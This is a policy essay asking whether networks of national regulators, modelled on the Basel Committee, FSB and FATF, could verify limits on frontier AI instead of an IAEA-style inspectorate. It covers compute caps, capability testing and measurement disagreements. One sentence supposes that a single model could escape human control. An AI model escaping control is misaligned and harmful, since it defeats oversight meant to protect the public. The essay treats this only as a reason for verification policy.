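# Regulator networks as an alternative to an international AI inspectorate

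## Regulator networks, inspectorates and limits on frontier AI

A transgovernmental regulatory network is a standing group of national regulators who deal directly with one another, usually without a treaty and without any power over the members. Bank supervisors have worked this way since 1975. They agree on common rules and put them into national law, and more recently they have begun to review one another's results, but no central body can compel a country to do what it agreed to. An inspectorate is an international body with its own staff and a legal right to enter sites and check compliance. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

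If governments ever agree on limits for the most capable AI systems, someone will have to check that companies comply. Some proposals would create a new inspectorate for this, modelled on the IAEA. But several governments already run offices that test advanced AI models, and those offices meet as a group. They could perhaps check compliance together, as bank supervisors do, or the job may need international inspectors with their own right of entry.

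### Regulators who deal with each other directly

The term "transgovernmental" comes from political science. In *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, Keohane and Nye (1974) objected to treating each state as a single actor, since parts of governments regularly deal with their counterparts abroad. They used the term for direct dealings "not controlled or closely guided by the policies of cabinets or chief executives". They attributed these dealings to personal contacts among officials and to conflicts between departments of the same government. A central banker, for example, may find more sympathy in another country's central bank than in the finance ministry at home.

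Anne-Marie Slaughter, an international lawyer, argued in *The Real New World Order* (1997) that the state was separating into courts, agencies and legislatures, each with its own foreign contacts, and that their networks were becoming the most effective form of international government. Regulators in such networks prefer the memorandum of understanding, a good-faith agreement between agencies that needs no presidential signature or parliamentary vote. Slaughter argued that regulators keep to these agreements out of self-interest. A securities regulator pursuing fraud across a border does better if its foreign counterpart has adopted similar rules, so each has a reason to do what it promised. Coercion remains national, because only national law is binding.

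That reasoning assumes that each country already regulates the matter, as countries did with banks and securities fraud. In *A New World Order* (2004), Slaughter described regulator networks as "incapable of exercising centralized coercive authority", and she expected states to keep acting as single units on important issues, above all security. Frontier AI is partly a security matter, so her reservation applies to it more than to most of her examples.

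### The three financial bodies

Writers on regulator networks cite the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision most. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set it up at the end of 1974 after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany. The German authorities had closed Herstatt in the middle of a trading day, after it had received Deutsche marks from its trading partners but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in New York. According to the committee's own history, one early aim was that no banking establishment should escape supervision. Its first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, divided supervision between the authority in a bank's home country and the authorities in the host countries where it operates.

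The Committee is best known for its capital standards. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The 1988 accord required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. These are a bank's assets, each multiplied by a factor for its riskiness, so a loan to a shaky company counts for more than a loan to a solid government. Almost every country with internationally active banks adopted the rule, including many that had no seat on the Committee. This is the best evidence that a network can spread a common rule without force. It is weaker evidence that members apply the rule in the same way, because the Committee itself admits that many people had lost faith in the ratios banks reported by the height of the 2007–09 financial crisis.

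The members of the Basel Committee are central banks and supervisory agencies, not governments as such. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, which account for over 90% of the world's banking assets according to *Basel Committee at 50* (Das and Byres, 2024). (Byres is a former secretary general of the Committee, so this is an insider's view.) Both the People's Bank of China and the US Federal Reserve are members. Politics still affects participation, however. According to the Committee's *Organisation and governance*, the Russian central bank remains a member but has lost access to all meetings at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the institution in Basel that houses the Committee.

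Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no formal supranational authority, and its decisions, which it makes by consensus, have no legal force. Its members commit to writing the standards into domestic law by an agreed date and to undergoing review. The Committee has a secretariat, staffed mostly by people on loan from the members, but no inspectors. According to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance of Banking*, the Committee is not an international organisation, has no legal personality and rests on a charter that is not a treaty.

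The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a wider brief. It monitors the whole financial system for weaknesses and coordinates the bodies that set standards for parts of it, including the Basel Committee. G7 finance ministers and central bank governors created its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999 on the advice of Hans Tietmeyer, president of Germany's Bundesbank. During the 2008 crisis, the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, called for the Forum to have more members and a stronger footing, and the FSB replaced it in April 2009. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries and a few other financial centres, along with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the standard-setting bodies.

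Since 2013 the FSB has been an association under Swiss law, which makes it a legal entity but gives it no power over its members. The members make decisions by consensus in a plenary. In the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), they promised to implement international standards and undergo periodic peer reviews, which are assessments by officials from other members. But under Article 23, the charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The FSB describes itself as working through "moral suasion and peer pressure".

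Securities regulators have the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). Eleven agencies from North and South America met in Quito in April 1983 and decided to turn their regional association into a worldwide one. Regulators from France, Indonesia, Korea and the United Kingdom joined the next year, according to the KNF, Poland's financial supervisor, in *International organizations*. IOSCO too had no founding treaty, and its legal form comes from a private bill of the Quebec legislature. Slaughter described its main purpose as building consensus for national legislation. It is much larger than the other two networks, with regulators from some 130 jurisdictions who together oversee more than 95% of the world's securities markets.

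### Inspection by right

The IAEA, founded in 1957, gets its power over nuclear sites from agreements that bind states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency.

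A country first sets up its own accounting system for nuclear material and declares to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much it holds and where. IAEA inspectors then visit the declared facilities, compare the accounts with what they find, weigh and sample material, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. So even an international inspectorate relies on a national authority, whose accounts it verifies. It adds a second check by people who do not work for the country under inspection.

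After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the agency had been visiting. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a further agreement that countries may accept or decline. It gives inspectors more information and access to places beyond the declared facilities, often at 24 hours' notice.

A state can refuse inspectors even when they have a legal right of entry. In 1993, North Korea refused the IAEA access to two suspect sites. The agency's board reported the refusal to the United Nations Security Council, the ordinary route for a breach, and North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons. The legal right was still useful because it made the refusal itself a violation that everyone could see, whereas a country breaks no rule by turning away visitors who have no right to enter.

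The five nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily, at facilities they have chosen to offer. They include the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading AI models. An AI inspectorate would need these two governments to accept mandatory inspections, including at facilities they had not offered, which they have never done for the IAEA.

### What a limit on frontier AI could be

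"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, uses the term for models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A frontier AI limit is an agreed ceiling or condition on developing or releasing such systems. Because the frontier moves, a limit that covers the most capable systems this year may not cover next year's, or may by then apply to much of the industry.

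One possible limit on frontier AI is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Governments might forbid any training run above a set number, or allow it only with a licence. Training compute depends on how many chips the developer runs, how fast they work and for how long, which makes it the closest equivalent in AI to the weight of uranium that a nuclear inspector measures. However, compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

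A capability threshold targets the danger more directly. If tests show that a model has a specified ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help, this triggers duties to tighten security around the model, notify the government and delay its release. The authorities have to agree on the test and on how hard testers must try before they may conclude that a model lacks an ability.

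A containment rule would govern developers' conduct. It might, for instance, require them to keep a model with dangerous abilities on machines with no route to the open internet while they test it. An inspector can check this by looking at network settings and logs, but a developer can change the settings an hour after the inspector leaves.

No international agreement sets such a limit. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Under the Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. But the Act does not set a limit, and it applies to one market with a common legislature and court.

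### The AI institutes and their network

A national AI institute is a government office that tests advanced AI models. The United Kingdom began with a taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into an AI Safety Institute that November, the same month the United States announced its own. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that these early institutes were all technical bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. They are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), respectively. The EU's AI Office does similar testing but is also a regulator.

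These offices formed a network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The founding members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which belongs to both the Basel Committee and the FSB, is not among them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes a forum for technical experts and sets out four areas of work: research, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and help for countries with less capacity. Members wrote that they "plan" or "intend" to do this work, often adding "as appropriate". They did not undertake to adopt common rules or to let other members review them, although the Basel charter includes both undertakings.

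In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took on the new role of coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The ten members stayed the same. The new name drops the word "safety", and nothing in the announcement suggests that the network will check companies' compliance with any rules.

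It would be unfair to judge a body less than two years old too harshly for this. The Basel Committee took thirteen years from its first meeting to agree its first capital accord, and it did not subject members to peer review until 2012, as Das and Byres recall. But most of the AI institutes do not supervise anyone, unlike the bank supervisors who sat on the committee in 1975.

### What a verification system has to do

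Verifying a limit means establishing whether a company has kept to it, with evidence beyond the company's own word. Any verification system has six tasks, whether a network or an inspectorate runs it.

1. Define the limit, closely enough that two authorities who examine the same training run reach the same answer.
2. Make it binding. A standard agreed abroad puts no duty on a company until a legislature or regulator at home imposes one.
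3. Look inside companies. Training records, data centres and unreleased models are private, and someone needs a legal right to see them. Bank supervisors get theirs from national law, IAEA inspectors from an agreement with the state.
4. Share findings. A developer may have its head office in one country, its data centre in another and its customers everywhere, and what an authority learns about it may be a trade secret or a military one.
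5. Check the checkers. A national authority may be short of staff, out of its depth or fond of its local champion, and other countries need some way of finding out. The Basel Committee has used its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) for this since 2012.
6. Respond to breaches, which includes the case where a government knows that its own company has gone over the limit and prefers to say nothing.

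## Deciding whether the problem suits a network

Bank capital rules spread across most of the world without a treaty or inspectorate. Whether limits on frontier AI could spread the same way depends on why countries adopted those rules. Some scholars credit regular contact between regulators, while others think most countries had little choice once the largest markets had adopted them.

### Learning from one another

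The case for networks starts with officials who do the same job and meet repeatedly. They learn each other's methods, copy what works and begin to care about their standing with colleagues abroad, who will notice if they fall behind. Slaughter opened her chapter on how networks could create world order with a remark by Joel Klein, an American antitrust official, praising programmes where "frontline enforcers can meet one another and try to solve common practical problems". Kal Raustiala, another international lawyer, made a more modest claim. David Zaring, a legal scholar who defends networks, noted in Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) that Raustiala wrote about how networks can complement treaties. On that view, a treaty might set a limit on AI while a network did the technical work of applying it.

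Insider trading, which means dealing in shares on information the public does not have, offers a way to test the claim because countries outlawed it at different times. Using data on 116 countries from 1977 to 2006, Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, found that cooperation between regulators went together with similar rules at home. But this is a correlation, and a government that already intends to clean up its stock market has reason both to pass a law and to seek out foreign regulators. Other researchers have since cited the study as evidence that newer and weaker regulators adopt the rules of powerful ones, in which case it matters a good deal which regulators they deal with.

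*The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* (2010) offers a rival explanation for the same laws. It found that governments were more likely to adopt and enforce them when they were competing for foreign capital, and when their electoral system made it easy for voters to punish them for a bad economy. A country gives up little by banning insider trading and may attract investors, but accepting a cap on training compute means giving up something its companies want. Even a strong result for insider trading would therefore be weak evidence about AI.

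### The pull of the largest markets

A dominant market is one so large that others gain by matching its rules or lose by ignoring them. Foreign companies that need to do business in New York must follow American rules, even if their regulators have never dealt with American officials. In *Even Giants*, Bach and Newman (2005) compared securities with personal data and argued that a market's influence also depends on regulatory capacity, roughly the expertise and legal powers to write rules and make companies follow them. The United States had both market size and regulatory capacity in securities, but in personal data it had an enormous market and no dedicated regulator.

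The two explanations overlap in poorer countries. According to *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), regulators and large banks there adopted international banking standards partly to improve their reputation with foreign investors and regulators, and partly because ideas reached them from international policy circles. The decisions that shaped their choices still came from Washington, London and Beijing.

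The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued that global rules hold when the governments of the largest economies agree on them, and that campaigners and international bodies matter much less. In *Transnational Activists, Democracy Deficits, and the Tragedy of the Institutional Commons* (Cato Unbound, 2007), he wrote that campaigners would rarely influence all the great powers at once, and would do so even less often as the number of great powers grew. If he is right, a network of AI institutes could help apply an agreement between the leading governments but could not substitute for one.

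### When others copy and when they resist

The most useful version of the dominant-market account explains why some rules spread easily and others do not. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, began with a dominant financial centre that changes a rule for domestic reasons. This was the United States, with the United Kingdom close behind. The American stock market then made up nearly half the value of the world's shares. If others decline to follow, a centre of that size would rather work to change their rules than give up its own.

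In her account, what happens next depends on whether other countries gain by copying the rule and whether their failure to copy it harms the centre. She chose four areas of finance to cover the combinations.

| Rule | Do others gain by copying? | Does failure to copy harm the centre? | How the rule spread | What the international body did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Yes | Yes, seriously | Mostly market pressure | Explained the standard and trained supervisors |
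| Money laundering | No, they gain by undercutting | Yes, seriously | Political pressure | Reviewed countries and penalised them |
| Accounting for share listings | Yes | Hardly | Market pressure | Gave largely American rules an international label |
| Sharing information on securities fraud | No | Somewhat | Bilateral agreements | Offered model agreements |

Banks lend heavily to one another, so a weak bank in one country can cause failures in another. In countries that report to the BIS, claims on other banks averaged about 58% of bank assets between 1983 and 1997. American regulators therefore had good reason to worry about foreign banks that held too little capital. Foreign regulators also had reason to copy the capital rule, because a bank under recognised capital standards looks like a safer partner. The governor of Australia's central bank said in 1995 that banks without them risked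 "being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions". By 1994, all 129 countries in a BIS survey had some kind of capital requirement, and 92% reported a method like Basel's. Simmons acknowledged that these figures might be exaggerated.

Money laundering created the opposite incentive. A country that keeps its banking secret attracts the money that stricter countries drive out, and it can charge more as its competitors disappear. Bankers in Liechtenstein complained that even a mild duty to report suspicious activity threatened the country's competitiveness. The United States, which bore some of the resulting crime, first tried to act alone. A 1988 law let the president shut uncooperative foreign banks out of the American payment-clearing system, but it had little effect, partly because the Treasury opposed it and because officials feared retaliation against American banks. In 1989 the rich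 industrial countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which reviews countries' laws and can blacklist those that fall short. Most industrial countries had made money laundering a crime by the time Simmons wrote, but much of Asia had not.

Accounting rules spread without such pressure. To list its shares in New York, the German carmaker Daimler-Benz had to restate its accounts under American rules, which turned a 1993 profit of 615 million marks into a loss of 1.8 billion. Other European companies adopted American or similar international rules because they wanted American investors' money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, could wait for companies to do this because bad accounts elsewhere did Americans little harm.

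Simmons admitted that information-sharing fitted her scheme worst. Regulators gain little by giving foreign counterparts confidential material about their own firms, so she expected few agreements to share it. But American regulators had more than ninety by the end of 1997. She concluded that she had probably underestimated the harm done when other countries refuse to help with fraud cases, and noted that the Americans could deal with it easily, one country at a time. Where her scheme places a problem therefore depends on a judgement about how much harm is at stake, which she conceded is hard to measure beforehand.

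### The bargain of 1987

The Basel Committee had been meeting for more than a decade without agreeing on a minimum capital ratio when two of its members, Britain and the United States, went ahead on their own. Their regulators published a joint proposal on 8 January 1987, after three months of talks in London and Washington. It set a common definition of capital and a risk weight for each class of asset, and it counted banks' off-balance-sheet commitments. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) justified the proposal on grounds of safety and competition. *Time* reported that most American and British banks would have to set aside more capital than normal, and that Paul Volcker, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, called the pact a "breakthrough".

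The two countries wanted others to adopt the rule too. In their *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve said their main aim was convergence among countries with major banking centres. When a member of parliament asked whether others would follow, the British minister Ian Stewart called the pact an important advance towards common international standards (Hansard, *International banking supervision*).

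Other governments had not helped to write the rule, but it was hard to ignore because the world's biggest foreign banks held more assets in the United States and Britain than anywhere else abroad. Simmons reported that, by some accounts, Japan, Germany and France accepted the proposal with minor changes because they worried that their banks might not meet the standards in the two dominant centres. On 10 December, eleven months after the bilateral deal, the Federal Reserve announced in *Agencies will seek public comment on a proposed framework for risk-based capital* (1987) that twelve leading industrial countries had jointly developed a framework.

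Simmons attributed the American push for international bank capital standards to the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among American mortgage lenders. The political scientist David Singer gave more weight to losses on Latin American debt, which hit American and British banks at the same time and led legislators to demand stricter rules. Regulators in either country would have put their own banks at a disadvantage by acting alone, so they sought an international rule. *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* (Verdier 2013) follows Singer and adds a supporting comparison. Securities regulators tried to agree on capital standards in the early 1990s and failed, because only the United Kingdom was in a crisis while the United States and Japan were indifferent or hostile.

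A harsher reading of the accord is that it shifted income from Japanese banks to American ones. On this reading, American politicians used an international rule to raise capital standards without political damage at home. Japan need not have gained anything, and agreed once the United States had used its market power to make the old arrangement unavailable. This fits Simmons's evidence better than the idea that experts learned from each other, since she too thought that the dominant centres had imposed most of the common financial rules of the 1980s and 1990s. The Basel Committee mattered afterwards, because it gave other countries a text to adopt and a place to learn how to apply it. But the committee had existed well before the accord, which came only after the two largest centres had decided on it.

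### Where networks fail

Law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier summarized his longer article against Slaughter's optimism in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009). He argued that networks work when all members want roughly the same thing and need only to coordinate, as when securities regulators in rich countries help each other pursue fraud. They do badly when a rule burdens some members more than others, or when a member can gain by quietly breaking it.

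He reasons that regulators answer to legislatures and industries at home, which care more about their own country's gain than the world's. Unlike a foreign minister, a bank supervisor cannot offer a trade concession in return for a stricter capital rule. If members disagree about who should bear the cost, they either weaken the standard or let the powerful members impose theirs. After they agree, each regulator comes under pressure to go easy on its own firms, and there is no central body to stop it.

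Verdier also rejected the idea, central to Simmons's account of bank capital, that markets would enforce the rules. Verdier wrote in 2013 that governments require banks to hold capital because banks would otherwise hold too little, and that the rule would be unnecessary if investors already punished thin capital. Thin capital makes a bank more profitable in good years, and many creditors expect a government rescue in bad ones. Before the 2008 crisis, the largest American investment banks operated under looser rules than commercial banks. They borrowed more against their capital and earned more, until they failed, merged or needed a rescue. Investors may well reward a country for announcing that it has adopted the Basel rules, but they cannot see how strictly its supervisors apply them. By the mid-1990s, for example, other regulators knew that Japan was letting its banks greatly overstate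 their capital.

This is a strong objection to one part of Simmons's argument, but it does not affect her explanation of why governments adopted the rule on paper, which is enough to account for the survey figures. For verification, however, the whole problem is that governments can adopt a rule without applying it.

Zaring replied on Opinio Juris that networks should be judged against the alternatives. He argued that countries fail to comply with treaties too, and that the grand institutions have often been slow and inactive because nearly every country belongs to them. He saw nothing second-rate about coordination, since people enter most contracts because both sides expect to benefit. Yet he gave networks only "two cheers" and conceded that the Basel Committee and its counterparts had done almost nothing visible in response to the financial crisis then under way.

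In *Response to D. Zaring* (Opinio Juris, 2009), Verdier replied that he was happy for networks to coordinate, and that the useful question was which kind of institution suits which problem. He saw promise in a middle way, in which countries with comparable rules recognise each other's regulation, keep reviewing it and withdraw recognition if standards slip. By the end of the exchange, their positions were close. Zaring's point about comparison applies with some force to AI, because a treaty provides no verification if no major power signs it. But Verdier's distinction is the one to apply first, because it shows a government what obstacles a network would face.

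### What the theories imply for a limit on frontier AI

The financial cases can only suggest how countries would behave under a limit on frontier AI, but they let us ask who could start a particular limit and who would want to break it.

The United States has the best claim to be the dominant centre, since American companies build many of the leading models and design most of the chips that train them. But Chinese companies also build leading models, and they don't need access to the American market the way Japanese banks needed access to New York. The 1987 pact on bank capital joined two allies, the United States and Britain, which could then put pressure on other countries. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an agreement between the United States and China, which are rivals, and neither could force the other to join.

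Regulatory capacity is also poorly matched to where the leading developers are. CAISI lacks regulatory powers, and the European Union, which has them and a large market, is home to few of those developers. The EU can set conditions for models that companies sell in Europe. But a cap on training compute has to bind a company at a data centre elsewhere, possibly while it trains a model it never intends to sell, and threatening to close the European market would do little to enforce that cap.

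**Does the dominant centre want the limit?** Simmons could assume the dominant centre's support because she studied rules it had already chosen. Neither the United States nor China has put a cap on training compute into law, so other countries currently have nothing to copy. Singer's account of 1987 suggests that a crisis hitting several leading countries at once might change this. The crisis would have to produce an agreement quickly. Das and Byres recalled that some jurisdictions began to resist parts of Basel III, the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, as the effects of that crisis faded.

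**Would others copy it or undercut it?** That depends on the type of limit. A shared method for testing models is like accounting rules, because a developer would rather run one set of tests than ten, and a small country saves money by using a method that larger ones accept. A containment rule is more like a bank capital rule. Some customers will pay for a developer with a reputation for careful security, but they cannot see much of what happens inside the company, which is Verdier's objection again.

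A cap on compute looks more like the rules against money laundering. A country that ignored it could attract researchers, investment and customers who wanted a stronger model, and it would gain more as more of the other countries complied. But unlike Liechtenstein, which could profit from secrecy while the crime happened elsewhere, a country that hosts a dangerous AI system is in danger from it too. A government that believed in the danger would therefore have less reason to cheat. Governments disagree about how large the danger is, though, and one that thought the system manageable, or feared a rival's system more, would still be tempted.

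**Does one defector undo the benefit?** In banking it usually does not. If a small country lets its banks hold too little capital, banks elsewhere are still safer than they were. With AI it depends on the limit's purpose. If the fear is that a single model could escape human control or help someone make a pathogen, one developer that exceeds the limit may cause the harm everywhere. If the aim is to slow the general pace of development so that governments can adapt, a limit that most leading developers observe still helps.

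The number of possible defectors is at least small for now, because few companies can afford the largest training runs. Simmons's reasoning suggests that this helps, because a dominant country can deal bilaterally with a source of harm that is easy to identify and stays in one place. It needs a broad institution mainly when the activity can move. A cap at a fixed number of operations would lose this advantage over time, as cheaper computing let more companies in more countries afford the same training run.

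Whoever expected to pass a cap first loses the most from it, and a cap may also keep a lagging country in second place. Compensation would have to come from outside AI, perhaps through trade or access to chips, and officials who test models cannot offer either. *Introduction to Symposium on Stavros Gadinis, Three Pathways to Global Standards* explains that Gadinis, a legal scholar, distinguished networks of regulators, which run on expertise, from networks of ministries, which answer to the political concerns of their states. The existing institute network brings together experts, but agreement on a cap would need ministries, and probably heads of government.

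An inspectorate is still not the only option for a cap. The FATF took on the hardest of Simmons's four cases without its own inspectors or a treaty giving it power over countries. It used mutual reviews and the threat of exclusion from business that its targets wanted, backed by pressure from the United States.

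## Writing a limit that every authority measures the same way

Governments can agree on a limit, put it into law in good faith and still disagree about whether a company has kept to it, because they measure differently. Bank supervisors had this problem after nearly every country had adopted the Basel capital ratio. They eventually measured the disagreement by asking banks to rate the same borrowers and comparing the answers.

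### One loan book, two capital ratios

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has €50 million of capital and has lent €1,000 million to companies, home buyers and other banks. The table shows the same loans under two invented sets of risk weights.

| Loans to | Amount (€m) | Risk weight, set A | Weighted amount, set A (€m) | Risk weight, set B | Weighted amount, set B (€m) |
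|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 500 | 100% | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| Home buyers | 300 | 40% | 120 | 20% | 60 |
| Other banks | 200 | 40% | 80 | 20% | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 700 | | 400 |
| Capital ratio | | | 50 ÷ 700 = 7.1% | | 50 ÷ 400 = 12.5% |

The bank breaches the 8% minimum under set A but passes easily under set B, even though it has the same borrowers and the same money to absorb losses.

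Real banks can end up with different weights because the Basel rules offer two ways of setting them. Most banks use the standardised approach, in which supervisors fix the weights. Since Basel II, the 2004 version of the rules, large banks have been able to use their own models if their supervisor agrees. These banks estimate how likely a borrower is to default, how much the borrower would owe at that point, and what share of that amount the bank would lose. Lower estimates mean lower weights, so the bank needs less capital. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledged that this gives banks an incentive to minimise the weights.

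### Asking banks to rate the same borrowers

The Committee began testing the models under its programme for checking consistency between members. The first exercise covered assets that banks hold for trading and involved 15 banks, according to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (January 2013). *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes a larger exercise on ordinary lending, which followed in July. It gave 32 international banks from 13 jurisdictions a common list of borrowers, made up of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. Each bank supplied the estimates it actually used, and only for borrowers to which it had some exposure.

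To measure the effect of these differences, the Committee calculated how each bank's capital ratio would change from an assumed 10% if it used the median risk weight for each borrower. One bank's ratio would have fallen by 2.2 percentage points, and another's would have risen by 1.8. Using the medians would have raised the first bank's risk-weighted assets by about 28%. But most of the banks agreed fairly well, and 22 of the 32 would have stayed within one percentage point of 10%.

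The spread was much wider for single loans than for whole banks, where high and low estimates partly cancel out. Bastos e Santos, Esho and colleagues (2020) noted in *Variability in risk-weighted assets* that risk weights for the same corporate loans differed by more than 600% at the extremes in the Committee's exercises.

Banks largely agreed on which of two borrowers was riskier but disagreed about how risky each one was. A minimum ratio depends on the level of risk, so agreement on the ranking does not determine whether a bank complies. AI institutes could have the same problem if they agreed on which of two models was more capable but not on whether either had crossed a threshold.

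Much of the disagreement arose because governments and big companies rarely default, which leaves banks little data on how much they would lose if one did. Some banks relied instead on expert judgement, or on data on medium-sized companies. For many of the governments on the list, the middle half of the banks' loss estimates covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. The Committee could not say which banks were right, since nobody knows the true risk, and it warned that an outlier was not necessarily wrong.

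The common list was meant to remove differences in what banks had lent on. Using supervisory data on more than 100 banks, the Committee concluded that those differences explained up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights for lending. The rest came from the practices of banks and supervisors. Of the practices it could quantify, two that depended on national rules explained only 3% and 5% of the overall variation. A review that compared only the text of each country's rules would therefore have missed much of the problem.

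The second study of lending could not use a common list, because mortgages and small-business loans are local, so in its *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2016) the Committee compared the estimates of 35 banks with what later happened to their loans. Depending on the type of loan, actual defaults averaged 87% to 97% of the estimates, but some banks had fewer than half the defaults they had estimated, and others had more than one and a half times as many. When the Committee adjusted for these differences, most banks again stayed between 9% and 11%, with extremes two to three points away. Many of the outliers had been through a local downturn, so some of their error may have been bad luck. Few banks had supplied more than five years of data, and the Committee admitted that it had not achieved some of its aims.

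Neither exercise proves that banks manipulated their models, but Bastos e Santos and colleagues came closer to testing that. For 76 large banks from 21 countries, they compared reported risk-weighted assets with an estimate derived from market prices. The gap was larger at banks short of capital, which gain most from a model that understates risk. The researchers also found that the gap varied between countries after they controlled for risk and bank characteristics. An AI developer just below a limit would have a similar reason to choose the most favourable way of counting.

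### A floor under the banks' own models

In December 2017 the members agreed on an output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain from using its own models without requiring every model to give the same answer. The risk-weighted assets those models produce must total at least 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. If set A in the table is the standardised approach and set B the bank's own model, the floor is 72.5% of €700 million, or €507.5 million. This lowers the bank's ratio from 12.5% to 9.9%, still well above the 7.1% under set A.

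The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) also required banks to publish the standardised figure, so that outsiders can see how much a bank's own models help it. The Committee withdrew the most flexible approach for loans to large companies and other banks, because defaults on these loans are too rare to support a reliable model.

Under the original timetable, the floor started at 50% in 2022 and did not reach 72.5% until 2027, fourteen years after the first studies. Banks used a common formula throughout, and their supervisors could demand the data, whereas the AI institutes start without a common formula or the power to demand data.

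### Counting operations

Training compute is the closest AI equivalent to a standardised risk weight. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while state laws in California and New York set theirs at 10^26. None of these thresholds is a cap, but a cap would also require counting operations.

For a typical language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

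6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

A training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations falls above the European line and below the American ones. An authority could check that figure from the hardware. If 16,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and the developer keeps them 40% busy, the run takes about 65 days. An authority that knew the number of chips and the dates but assumed the chips were 30% busy would get 2.7 × 10^25 instead. This error matters only for a model close to one of the lines.

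Another advantage of compute for a regulator is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when stopping still costs little, whereas capabilities can't be tested until a model exists.

The harder part is deciding which computation to count. Developers train a model on a large body of text and then train it further on particular tasks, sometimes using material generated by another model. One authority might count all of this and another only the first stage. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so an authority that based its calculation on the full parameter count would overstate the total. A written rule can settle these questions, much as the Basel Committee can define what counts as a default.

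Compute is a weak measure of danger, however it is counted. Better training methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, and developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time on each answer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose co-leads work in Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold. Several large Chinese developers contributed to the paper. Its definition is not the Chinese government's position, but it suggests that a compute figure might not be the obvious starting point for an agreement that includes China.

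### Testing for abilities

A capability threshold avoids this weakness because it covers any model with the dangerous ability, even a small one that was cheap to train. But whether a model crosses the threshold depends on how it is tested.

Testers have to choose the tasks, the instructions, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the rules for marking. They also have to decide when to give up, because a model that fails at first may succeed with better instructions or more time. Specialists use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Two institutes could apply the same written threshold and reach opposite conclusions because one had a week and a few staff while the other had months.

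Testers also cannot check their results against real outcomes, as the Basel Committee did in 2016 when it compared estimates with actual defaults. Governments hope there will never be much data on AI-assisted attacks that kill large numbers of people. The Committee found the widest disagreement in a similar case, bank lending to governments that almost never default.

### What the institutes have tested together

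The AI institutes have published three relevant joint exercises. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), SQuAD2.0 (whether a model answers from a given passage) and MMMLU (fourteen languages). Their technical staff met weekly and recorded the choices each team made. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the model was probably too good for some of the tests to reveal much. The members accepted this because they wanted to learn how to test together, not to produce new scores.

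The main lesson, TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported, was that small differences in method could change the results. Techniques for optimising the model could also change them. Optimising usually means making the model cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. Even in a test of school mathematics, one team might let the model write out its working while another asks for the answer alone, or one marking program might reject a correct number because it came with a currency sign.

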